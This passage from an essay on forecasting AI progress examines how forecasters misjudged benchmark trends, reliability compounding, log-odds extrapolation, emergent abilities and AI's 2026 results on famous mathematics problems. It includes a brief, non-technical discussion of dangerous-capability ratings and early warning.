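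Todd also scored five forecasts that he gave the panel in August 2025 and could assess by October 2026. Three were within the range he had thought likely, and two were much too slow. Early in 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would continue, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was reasonable, but progress continued at the faster rate.

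He did better than most on the time horizon. He predicted six hours by the end of 2026, and in October he thought this forecast was on track. His forecast that leading AI companies would be earning $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

### How the choice of questions affects the verdict

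The same forecasters can look too cautious or too hopeful depending on the questions they are asked. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress for a Metaculus tournament with prize money, and by June 2023 69 of them had clear answers. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of new research papers. These errors roughly cancelled out, so the forecasts showed no overall bias.

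The forecasters looked too pessimistic on questions about benchmarks and too optimistic on questions about computing power, so their overall result depended on the mix of questions. Prieto doubts that all the questions were really about AI. Some were about a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, which scientists mostly use for simulations rather than for training AI. Others were about how many papers would appear within about six months, which may depend more on conference deadlines than on progress.

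Even with prize money, the forecasters did only slightly better than someone who treated every result in the permitted range as equally likely. They also did worse than Metaculus users usually do on this type of question. Either AI is unusually hard to forecast, or these questions attracted less careful answers.

Forecasters who underestimate benchmark scores may not be underestimating AI's usefulness as much, because organisers seldom ask them about tests that AI has already mastered, and companies compete to raise their scores on the best-known tests. But forecasters underestimated revenue by even more, and revenue does not have these problems, since customers have no reason to pay for a high score that does not help them.

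Forecasters have also overestimated some progress in AI itself. Robots and game-playing programs improved more slowly than researchers surveyed in 2016 expected. In the first year of Steinhardt's contest, forecasters were too optimistic about one of the four benchmarks, which tests whether AI can recognise pictures altered to fool it. They expected a score of 70.4%, and the result was 66.6%.

The clearest evidence that forecasters underestimate AI progress comes from a short period, starting in 2021, when language models improved very quickly. The researchers surveyed in 2016 showed no such bias, and neither did Metaculus forecasters overall, although most of the Metaculus questions closed before or soon after ChatGPT appeared. If progress slowed, forecasters who had raised all their estimates because of the last five years could start to overestimate it.

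Few questions have been about dangerous abilities. The 2025 survey included some about the ratings that OpenAI gives its own models for different kinds of risk. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium that year and a 65% chance that the rating for acting autonomously would, and both rose. The median chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high was 30%, but it rose too.

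Under OpenAI's rules, a model could reach the high rating for weapons either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving someone with basic training significant help in creating a threat. Many respondents argued that a new kind of threat was unlikely. Epoch AI thinks they were right about that but paid too little attention to the help models could give beginners.

Respondents also underestimated scores on Cybench, the benchmark closest to hacking. Many had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, which could bring more scrutiny. They were predicting what companies would disclose rather than what their models could do. If the companies had kept their scores secret, the low forecasts would have looked accurate even though the models were just as good at hacking.

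## Why can steady progress still surprise forecasters?

Benchmark scores have often risen faster than forecasters expected, even when the technology was improving at a fairly constant rate. Part of the reason is arithmetical, since small, regular improvements can have almost no visible effect for years and then a large one within months.

### A hundred steps in a row

Small differences in reliability compound over a long task. If any mistake ruins a 100-step task, a system that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the task only 0.6% of the time. The completion rate rises to 37% at 99% reliability per step, and to 90% at 99.9%.

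Now suppose engineers halve the system's error rate every six months, with no acceleration at all.

| Months | Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0.6% |
| 6 | 97.5% | 8% |
| 12 | 98.75% | 28% |
| 18 | 99.4% | 53% |
| 24 | 99.7% | 73% |
| 30 | 99.8% | 86% |

If the developer tried the task 20 times at the start, it would have an 89% chance of seeing no success. Six months later, it would have an 81% chance of at least one success in 20 tries. For a dangerous task, such as a long attack on a computer network, a developer who waited for the first success would get very little warning. Counting the steps completed before the first mistake would give much more warning, because the average would rise from 19 at the start to 36 after six months and 57 after a year.

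Real tasks are less tidy than this example. A system that notices and repairs half its mistakes gains as much as it would from six months of progress in the example. But if it can't do one of the steps, it will never complete the task, however good it is at the other 99. Once engineers fix that weakness, the system could suddenly start to succeed.

### S-curves and log-odds

Most benchmarks contain a few easy problems, many of medium difficulty and a few very hard ones. So as models improve, the score tends to rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, which looks like a stretched S on a graph.

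Forecasters can straighten this curve by converting the score into log-odds:

ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of problems the model solves and ln is the natural logarithm. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, lower scores have negative log-odds, and higher scores have positive ones. If the log-odds rise from −3 by one unit a year, the score goes from 5% to 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The yearly gain starts at about 7 percentage points, reaches 23 in the middle and falls back to 7, although the pace in log-odds never changes.

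Todd blames some of his own errors on overlooking this. He had treated a rise from 2% to 4% as more like one from 10% to 12%, when it represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. His doubling rule is a good approximation for low scores, because in log-odds the step from 2% to 4% equals one from 10% to about 18%. But scores can't keep doubling, since 60% would become 120%.

Forecasters can also overestimate progress on the steep part of the curve. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey used this argument to predict a score of around 90% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the best score was 81%. Epoch AI found the shortfall slightly puzzling, because flawed questions probably made up only 5–10% of the test. However, the models it had run had together solved only 87% of the problems, so the rest were evidently very hard for all of them.

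### The FrontierMath scores

Scores on the math benchmark FrontierMath are a well-known example of a sudden rise. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model must submit an answer that a computer can check, such as a number. The best score was 2% in late 2024, rose to 24% after OpenAI announced o3 that December, and was about 41% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

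However, the 94% comes from a new version of the problem set, and the other scores come from older ones. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* explains that Epoch AI released the new version on 12 June 2026 to deal with errors in 42% of the problems. In the main set, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed 5. The correction made a big difference. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, scores 67% on the new version, while the best score on the old version at the end of that year was 41%.

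Epoch AI has also tested older models on the corrected problems, so the scores can be compared directly. According to Epoch AI's model page *o3*, OpenAI's o1 from December 2024 scores 15% and the version of o3 released in April 2025 scores 33%. The 67% comes from a similar page, *GPT-5.2*.

The table shows the trend from each starting score to December 2025, extended to the start of September 2026. The first two rows use the old scores, and the last two use only the corrected version.

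| Starting score | Score in December 2025 | Forecast from log-odds | Forecast from a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (before o3) | 41% | 90% | 69% |
| 24% (o3, OpenAI's result) | 41% | 55% | 53% |
| 15% (o1) | 67% | 93% | Over 100% |
| 33% (o3) | 67% | 91% | Over 100% |

For example, the log-odds rose from −1.73 for o1 to 0.71 for GPT-5.2 in 359 days. At the same rate, they would reach 2.52 after another 266 days, which corresponds to a score of 93%. The actual score of 94% almost exactly matched this steady progress. A straight line through the percentage scores would have predicted a score above 100%, which is impossible.

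With the old scores, the forecast depends mostly on whether it starts from 2% or 24%, although the two results appeared within weeks of each other. OpenAI measured the 24% itself. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that OpenAI used 180 problems, compared with 290 in Epoch AI's tests, and may have given the model more computing power. The highest score Epoch AI measured for o3 on the old version was about 19%.

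The log-odds method's success here is less impressive than it looks. Each forecast uses only two scores, and nobody could have made the 93% forecast in December 2025, because the corrected problems did not exist yet. Someone using the old scores could have predicted 90%, but errors in so many problems would probably have kept any model from scoring that high. The formula assumes a perfect system would score 100%, which isn't true if the answer key has errors.

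In August 2025, Todd forecast that the score would reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Comparing his 32% with the 94% exaggerates his error, since the problems changed, but his forecast was also too low for the original problems. The best model had already passed 32% by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% in March 2026.

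Todd's two figures imply that he expected log-odds to rise by about 1.1 a year after 2026. Between o1 and GPT-5.2, log-odds on the corrected problems rose by about 2.5 a year. Besides misjudging the shape of the curve, he had not fully trusted the faster trend that began in 2024. He made a similar error on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. He predicted a best score of 23% by the end of 2026, but it was already 53% at the end of 2025. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by then, and his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

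The AI Digest respondents had forecast FrontierMath scores very well, with a median of 40% for the end of 2025, partly because opposite errors cancelled out. The median was about 30% below the eventual result among those who answered before o3, and about 10% too high among those who answered after it. The analyst who wrote up the survey for Epoch AI had also reacted too strongly to o3, and in May 2025 expected a score clearly above 50%. The analyst thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast, because about three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. But a problem's level did not predict well whether a model could solve it, partly because models can sometimes guess the answer from an informal argument.

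### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Researchers have also argued about whether AI's abilities themselves develop suddenly. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Deep Ganguli and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that developers could predict fairly well how much a language model's general error in predicting text would fall as they made it larger and trained it for longer, but could predict less well what the model would then be able to do. For example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got less than 1% of three-digit addition problems right. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%.

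Jason Wei and colleagues made a broader case the same year in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones do not, and they collected dozens of examples. They argued that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted these abilities.

In a 2023 reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the models. Arithmetic tests usually give no credit unless every digit is right, so a five-digit answer is like the hundred-step example with five steps. A model that gets each digit right half the time will get the whole answer right only 3% of the time. At 80% per digit it gets 33% of answers right, and at 95% it gets 77%.

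When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, its improvement with size looked gradual. They also found that more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, showed up under just two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit. Small tests made gradual improvement even harder to see, because a model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries will usually score zero on 100 questions, just like a model that can never succeed.

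This argument explains many of the jumps, but the consequences of an ability can still be sudden. An attack that completes 99 of its 100 steps has failed, so an all-or-nothing score is the right way to judge whether a model can do harm. Partial credit is more useful for early warning. But to use it in a forecast, a developer has to know which partial successes lead to complete success, and how good the model must become at them. Smooth measures are much easier to find after the ability has appeared.

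Some jumps in performance also remain when models are graded with scores that can change gradually. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by their size. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until their prediction error fell below a certain level, and then they improved. The same pattern appeared with gradual scores.

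Most of this debate was about what happens as models get larger, but size has since become a less complete guide to what they can do. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. They thought it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow or stop, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI began to speed up AI research.

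### Trends in time horizons and a combined index

A forecaster can reduce the problem of a single test's S-curve by extrapolating a broader measure, such as the time horizon, which has no upper limit in principle. If the time horizon doubles every d months, it will be 2^(t/d) times as long after t months.

This method is very sensitive to the choice of models. Epoch AI lists METR's 50% time horizon as 39 minutes for o1 and 2 hours for o3, which came out four months later. That is a doubling about every two and a half months. Someone who extended that rate for another year would have predicted about 60 hours by April 2026, but even in late 2026 the best listed result was 17 hours 25 minutes. Panel forecasts of the 80% horizon were too low over a similar period, so predictions of closely related measures could err in either direction.

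Another option is to combine many benchmarks into one scale, as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* does. When the best models reach the top of an easy benchmark, harder ones can still separate them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on the index, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

The index shows how wrong a forecast can be when the pace of progress changes. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 among models that do not reason this way. A forecaster who started from 130 in June 2024 and assumed 6 points a year would have expected a score of 142 in June 2026. OpenAI's o1 passed that level in December 2024, and by June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.

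Epoch AI also found that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% around October 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with the spread of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning. Forecasters could not have foreseen the arrival of a new training method by extending the earlier trend. Even afterwards, they needed time to tell whether the faster pace would last.

The faster trend has predicted scores fairly well since then. Starting from Fable 5's score in June 2026, a gain of 14 points a year would give about 166 in mid-September, which is what GPT-6 Astra scored, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. By late November the best score was 173, about four points above the trend, or more than three months of progress at that rate.

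That could be another acceleration, but the scores are not precise enough to be sure. Epoch AI's 90% range for Fable 5 ran from 159 to 166, a gap equal to almost six months of progress at the recent rate. Epoch AI also revises its estimates. It gave GPT-5.2 a score of 153 in one set of figures and 155 in another.

A single index can also hide differences between fields. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematics version of the index but 164 on the software engineering version, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. A government worried about new attacks on encryption might learn more from the mathematics trend, and one worried about hacking from the software trend.

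### What happens when models reach 100%?

A benchmark saturates when the best models solve nearly everything in it. FrontierMath has an extra set of exceptionally difficult problems, called Tier 4. GPT-5.2 scores 32% on the corrected version. In 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that this newer model had scored 98% on Tier 4, and by late November the best score was 100%.

Tier 4 contains only 43 problems. A model that solves 42 has log-odds of 3.7, but a model that solves all 43 has infinite log-odds, so the formula gives no usable trend and the test can't show whether the next model is better. The same thing has happened on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test more closely related to dangerous abilities. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, so a later model could be much better at hacking without scoring higher.

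Time horizons have a similar weakness. METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which requires tasks that the model fails fairly often. If the model completes most of the longest tasks, METR has to extend its curve of success rate against task length beyond them, and the estimate depends heavily on whether that curve is right.

Researchers can write a harder test, but a new test has no past scores to extrapolate. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Burnham, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 significant problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. The problems are written in Lean, and an AI system has to prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget. This is much closer to research than finding an answer that someone already knows. AI had solved other open problems by then, but those results did not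 give forecasters a series of scores on these 68.

Changes in how researchers run a test can also look like progress. In November 2025, Epoch AI let models process and produce ten times as much text on each FrontierMath problem, because models were increasingly reaching the old limit. It retested some of the best recent models under the new limit, but any gain over the older scores may still reflect both better models and the higher limit.

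### Scores and useful work

Even a reliable trend in scores may not predict useful work. On RE-Bench, the test of machine-learning research problems, the best AI system slightly exceeded the human experts' standard in 2025. That does not imply that AI can take over the research. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench's tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research may involve millions of lines of code and many jobs running in parallel.

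A different worry about FrontierMath is that OpenAI's access to it could raise its models' scores. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI holds back some of the solutions and compares results on the two groups of problems. On the main set, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI could see and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, the figures were 25% and 55%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so there is no clear sign that access raised the score.

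Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become more impressive as fast as optimists expect, but more useful only as fast as sceptics expect. The AI Digest survey partly supports him, since respondents predicted most benchmark scores more accurately than real-world effects. But they greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue, which suggests that customers found the models useful sooner than even the optimists expected.

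### Abilities that start at zero

Extrapolation is hardest for things AI can't yet do at all. If every past score on a test is zero, there is no upward trend to extend, and converting the scores to log-odds doesn't help because a score of zero has log-odds of minus infinity. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) argues that people who extrapolate from present abilities underestimate what AI will do later, because they tend to imagine a better version of today's systems and overlook abilities that don't exist yet.

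His examples include a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could and could not do. The table left out programming, mathematics, answering questions and making pictures, which were among AI's most prominent uses by 2025. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far their fields had come towards human ability in the previous 20 years. He extrapolated from their answers and concluded that human-level AI was a century or more away.

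Erdil makes a similar criticism of a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu started from the share of work that existing language models could affect, about 20%, and assumed that only 23% of that would be worth automating, which leaves less than 5% of all work. Erdil considers the result reasonable for a technology that is just a better language model, but he expects AI to take on many tasks outside the original 20% within those ten years.

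He accepts that extrapolation is often better for tasks AI can already do at least passably. For other tasks, he would ask how much computing power and data the human brain needs, and how hard it would be to discover a learning method as good as the brain's. He estimated that developers already had enough computing power and data for most tasks, and lacked only the learning method.

To estimate when developers might make this discovery, he used evolution as an upper limit. Producing the brain could have taken evolution up to 10^45 calculations, while AI developers had used between 10^26 and 10^30 so far. He assumed the discovery was equally likely at each tenfold increase between those points. If developers' total grew a thousandfold by 2030, they would cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 tenfold increases, which gives a chance of roughly 20%. He halved this to roughly 10% to allow for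 errors in the model, then argued the true chance of human-level AI by 2030 was significantly higher, because developers could make up for a worse method with more computing power.

Erdil's historical examples are good evidence that people overlook new abilities, but he chose them after seeing what happened. Reasoning from the brain has also failed before, as with Moravec's dates for robots. Erdil's own figure depends heavily on the assumption that every tenfold increase is equally likely to bring the discovery, and no record of similar discoveries exists to test this.

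## What did forecasters expect of AI in mathematics, and what happened?

Mathematics is the first science in which forecasts of original discovery by AI have been clearly tested, because forecasters had named unsolved problems in advance and a computer can check a formal proof. Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would prove an important theorem within ten years, but none did. More recently, most forecasters expected that AI would not solve the hardest problems for years or decades. AI systems settled several of these problems between May and December 2026.

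### Forecasts from 2024 to 2026

Many of the forecasts concern the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. Only one had been solved before 2026. In the table, the first forecast and Todd's own come from Todd. The panel is the one in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. LEAP (2025) gives the panel's question in full, and the 2030 figure comes from the website Aigazine. The forecasts by superforecasters and by the mathematician Terence Tao come from Williams (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The last row comes from Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

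| When | Who | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Over 1,000 AI researchers | AI solves an unsolved problem, such as a Millennium problem | Median of about 2054 |
| August–September 2025 | Panel of 277 experts | AI solves a Millennium problem or substantially assists in solving one | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| 2025 | Todd | AI solves a Millennium problem | 7% by December 2027 |
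| Autumn 2026 | Superforecasters | Someone solves a further Millennium problem | 10% by the end of 2026 |
| 2026 | Terence Tao | An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Perhaps 2050 |
| November 2026 | Metaculus users | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 2035 |

AI solved its first Millennium problem in September 2026, 21 months after the survey whose median forecast was about 2054. For Todd, the surprise was 3.8 bits. If the panel's experts had spread their 20% probability evenly over the years to 2030, they would have given about a 4% chance of success by that September, which makes the surprise about 4.6 bits.

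The wording of the questions can't explain these misses. The panel's question was easy to satisfy because it required only substantial assistance from AI. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was much harder to satisfy, requiring the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Yet in August 2025, Metaculus users gave the harder event a 27% chance before 2030, higher than the 20% chance the experts gave the easier one by 2030.

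The median Metaculus forecast also moved in the wrong direction, from December 2033 in January 2025 to August 2035 that summer and December 2035 in June 2026. By then, AI had already disproved a well-known conjecture. Fewer than 20 people had answered, though, and Mowshowitz points out that many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date.

Some people expected success sooner. In July 2025, traders on a small play-money market, *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, put a 55% chance on 2025 to 2029. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the kind of progress that followed. Schmidt made his forecast that same month, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, called it "pure fantasy". Todd picked out the forecast after the event, so it is weak evidence that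 Schmidt is a good forecaster.

When asked in September 2025 whether a human or an AI would solve the Riemann hypothesis, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström bet on AI but gave no date. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) recalls reasoning that people had struggled with the problem for so long that any solution in the near term would probably involve AI.

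### From May to September 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* presented an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems whose solutions specialists had found but not published. OpenAI noted that such proofs were hard to verify without expert review.

The first famous result came on 20 May, when OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. Erdős had conjectured that, as points are added to a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The model found arrangements with more such pairs than this limit allows. OpenAI reported that the key ideas came from algebraic number theory, a very different part of mathematics. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*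 (2026).

In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude Fable 5 model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The Jacobian determinant of a polynomial map measures how much the map stretches space around each point. The conjecture says that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the first. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions. Anyone can check it by calculating the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. One mathematician told Fortune (2026) that the change was "very unsettling", especially for junior mathematicians.

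OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed on 1 August and presented solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing problems. Finding all ten results would have taken about $2,000 of computing at the company's prices, according to a statement quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

The first Millennium problem that AI solved was about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the fluid starts to move infinitely fast. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that it can. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and sent each other almost 5 million messages. Another model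 then wrote the proof in Lean in 17 hours. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars.

The proof relies on an outside force acting on the fluid. Scientific American reported that the proof solves the problem as the Clay Institute wrote it, but that many experts imagine the problem without such a force. Some may say that OpenAI used a loophole. A forecaster who had predicted that AI would solve a Millennium problem would be right by the official wording, even if she had been thinking of the version without a force.

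### From October to December 2026

On 6 October OpenAI published hundreds of results at once. Williams counts 706 significant results, while *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 problems. OpenAI described 63% of these problems as fully solved, and had solved special cases of another 27%. At first, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

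OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so the success rate was around 9%. This rate is much more useful to a forecaster than a list of successes alone. Leech and colleagues also compared the results with an AI-compiled list of 500 leading open problems and found apparent proofs for 90 of them.

One of the October papers was about the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, these points all lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane, with real parts between 0 and 1. The hypothesis is that their real parts are all exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, which by symmetry also rules out any below 1/8. Until then, mathematicians had excluded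 only thin regions along the edges of the strip, which narrow towards zero width farther up and down it.

Later that month OpenAI solved half of another Millennium problem by proving that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind the forces between particles, exists in the sense mathematicians require. The other half, about a "mass gap", was still open in late November, according to Dan Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026).

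On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code and also covered a broader version of the hypothesis. On the same day, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) notes that the Riemann proof surprised even people who had followed October's news closely. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls being asked at a dinner the evening before the release whether an AI proof was still several years away. He says he advised against being sure of such things and mentioned the 7/8 result.

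On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. The paper gives an operator with no such subspace. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), a post on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and that proof checkers accepted a formal version.

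P versus NP was still open on 3 December, according to Quanta Magazine's report on a related result. This Millennium problem asks whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve.

### What the computer checks

Even a valid formal proof may not prove the theorem that people care about. The committee of physicists that examined OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof reported that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed.

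The Riemann hypothesis was easier in this respect, because a formal statement of it was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release, on four grounds:

1. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement in Mathlib.
2. Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
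3. Two separate programs confirmed that the theorem he had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several independent proof checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The mathematician Michael Rubinstein made his own check. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that the theorems depended on 1,484,729 declarations, which are definitions and smaller proved statements. Suppose that human referees had checked these by hand and missed an error in only one in a million. The chance that no error had got through would be

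(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,484,729 ≈ 23%

Nobody could have put much trust in a proof of that length without a computer to check it.

People still don't fully understand the Riemann proof. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version shortened by a factor of more than 200, to about 76,000 lines. But the central inequality in Rubinstein's 265-page guide for human readers still depended on 13 hypotheses that the guide itself did not prove. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof must give people insight, and that the AI proofs have not done so. This lack of insight may matter a great deal to mathematicians but much less to someone worried about dangerous discoveries, because an attack on a cipher works whether or not anyone understands why.

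### How much did people contribute?

The human contribution varied widely. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reported that most results in October came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. People chose the problems, and the models did most of the remaining work.

The Navier–Stokes proof depended much more on earlier human ideas. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had found how to build a singularity from an infinite series of well-behaved flows, but their method needed a force that was not smooth, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. The AI agents' main achievement was to make the force smooth. OpenAI acknowledged that it had taken up the problem because of rumours that Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved a Millennium problem. They had not, but they had used AI models from both companies to settle several closely related questions.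 Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI might have benefited from his and Alpöge's private work, and the two sides gave different accounts of what happened.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges*, reported that Alpöge and Buckmaster had progressed slowly for most of a year, then rapidly from mid-August. Buckmaster compared it to Deep Blue beating Kasparov.

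Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis. In the statement that Mowshowitz quotes, he says he combined two ideas from a simpler setting, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI published a result he built on, to 16 November. Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* that AI could not have done it alone. This is plausible for November's models, but nobody has published a test in which the same model is given the problem without Alpöge's guidance.

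None of these results shows general scientific ability, since people had posed all the questions. After the unit distance result, Bubeck told The Washington Post (2026) that the models "don't have broader agendas", meaning they did not connect one problem to a larger research programme. By late November, according to Häggström, a colleague was arguing that AI lacked creativity because it had never come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström considers this moving the goalposts. The colleague's argument is a fair objection to the claim that AI can do all of mathematics, but forecasters had been asked about solving problems.

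### Why most forecasters were too late

Todd thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and having new insights. Lance Fortnow similarly argued in December 2025, according to the digest *AI for Mathematics*, that winning contests was only one part of mathematics, which also involves finding useful definitions and questions. Tao made a related point in March 2026, saying mathematicians valued the Riemann hypothesis partly because they were fairly sure that a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

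AI may be particularly good at finding such connections, because one model can draw on techniques from many fields. The unit distance result used number theory to answer a question about geometry. Leech and colleagues note that the October paper on the zeta function described its contribution as making two existing methods work together. AlphaGo's makers had also succeeded mainly by combining known techniques.

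Reference classes misled forecasters too. A simple rule for a problem that has been open for T years gives it a chance of

t / (T + t)

of falling in the next t years. The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years, so the rule gives a chance of 0.6% for the next year and about 0.07% for the next 40 days. Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast in which Claude itself gave a proof a 0.05% chance within a 40-day window, and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. That forecast carried 11 bits of surprise. The rule assumes that the next year's efforts will resemble those of the past, but 10,000 agents working for 88 hours put in 880,000 hours, as many as one person would in 440 years of full-time work. An agent's hour is not equivalent to a mathematician's, but the total effort had clearly changed.

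Formal checking made effort on this scale practical. Thousands of agents can build on each other's results without trusting them, because Lean rejects any step that does not follow. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that once a definition or minor result is in Lean's library, everyone can reuse it. Fortnow's blog, Computational Complexity (2026), noted that Lean had a major role in both Navier–Stokes projects. Buckmaster held back one result because its check had not finished.

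However, long searches can't fully explain these results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* put the average October result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate would cost $100 to $1,000. More than half of those results had no complete Lean proof when they appeared. The models had therefore become much better at finding proofs, not just at checking many attempts. Training on problems with checkable answers probably helped, but the companies have not published enough detail to show how much.

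Some people may have overcorrected after November. Mowshowitz reports that bettors' estimate of the chance that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week. He thinks 5% was too low, but calls the jump an overreaction. Experts also disagree about how close a proof is. Aaronson wrote on 25 November that he felt one was "not far", while Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), still did not expect to see one in his lifetime.

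### Was the Riemann proof a warning sign?

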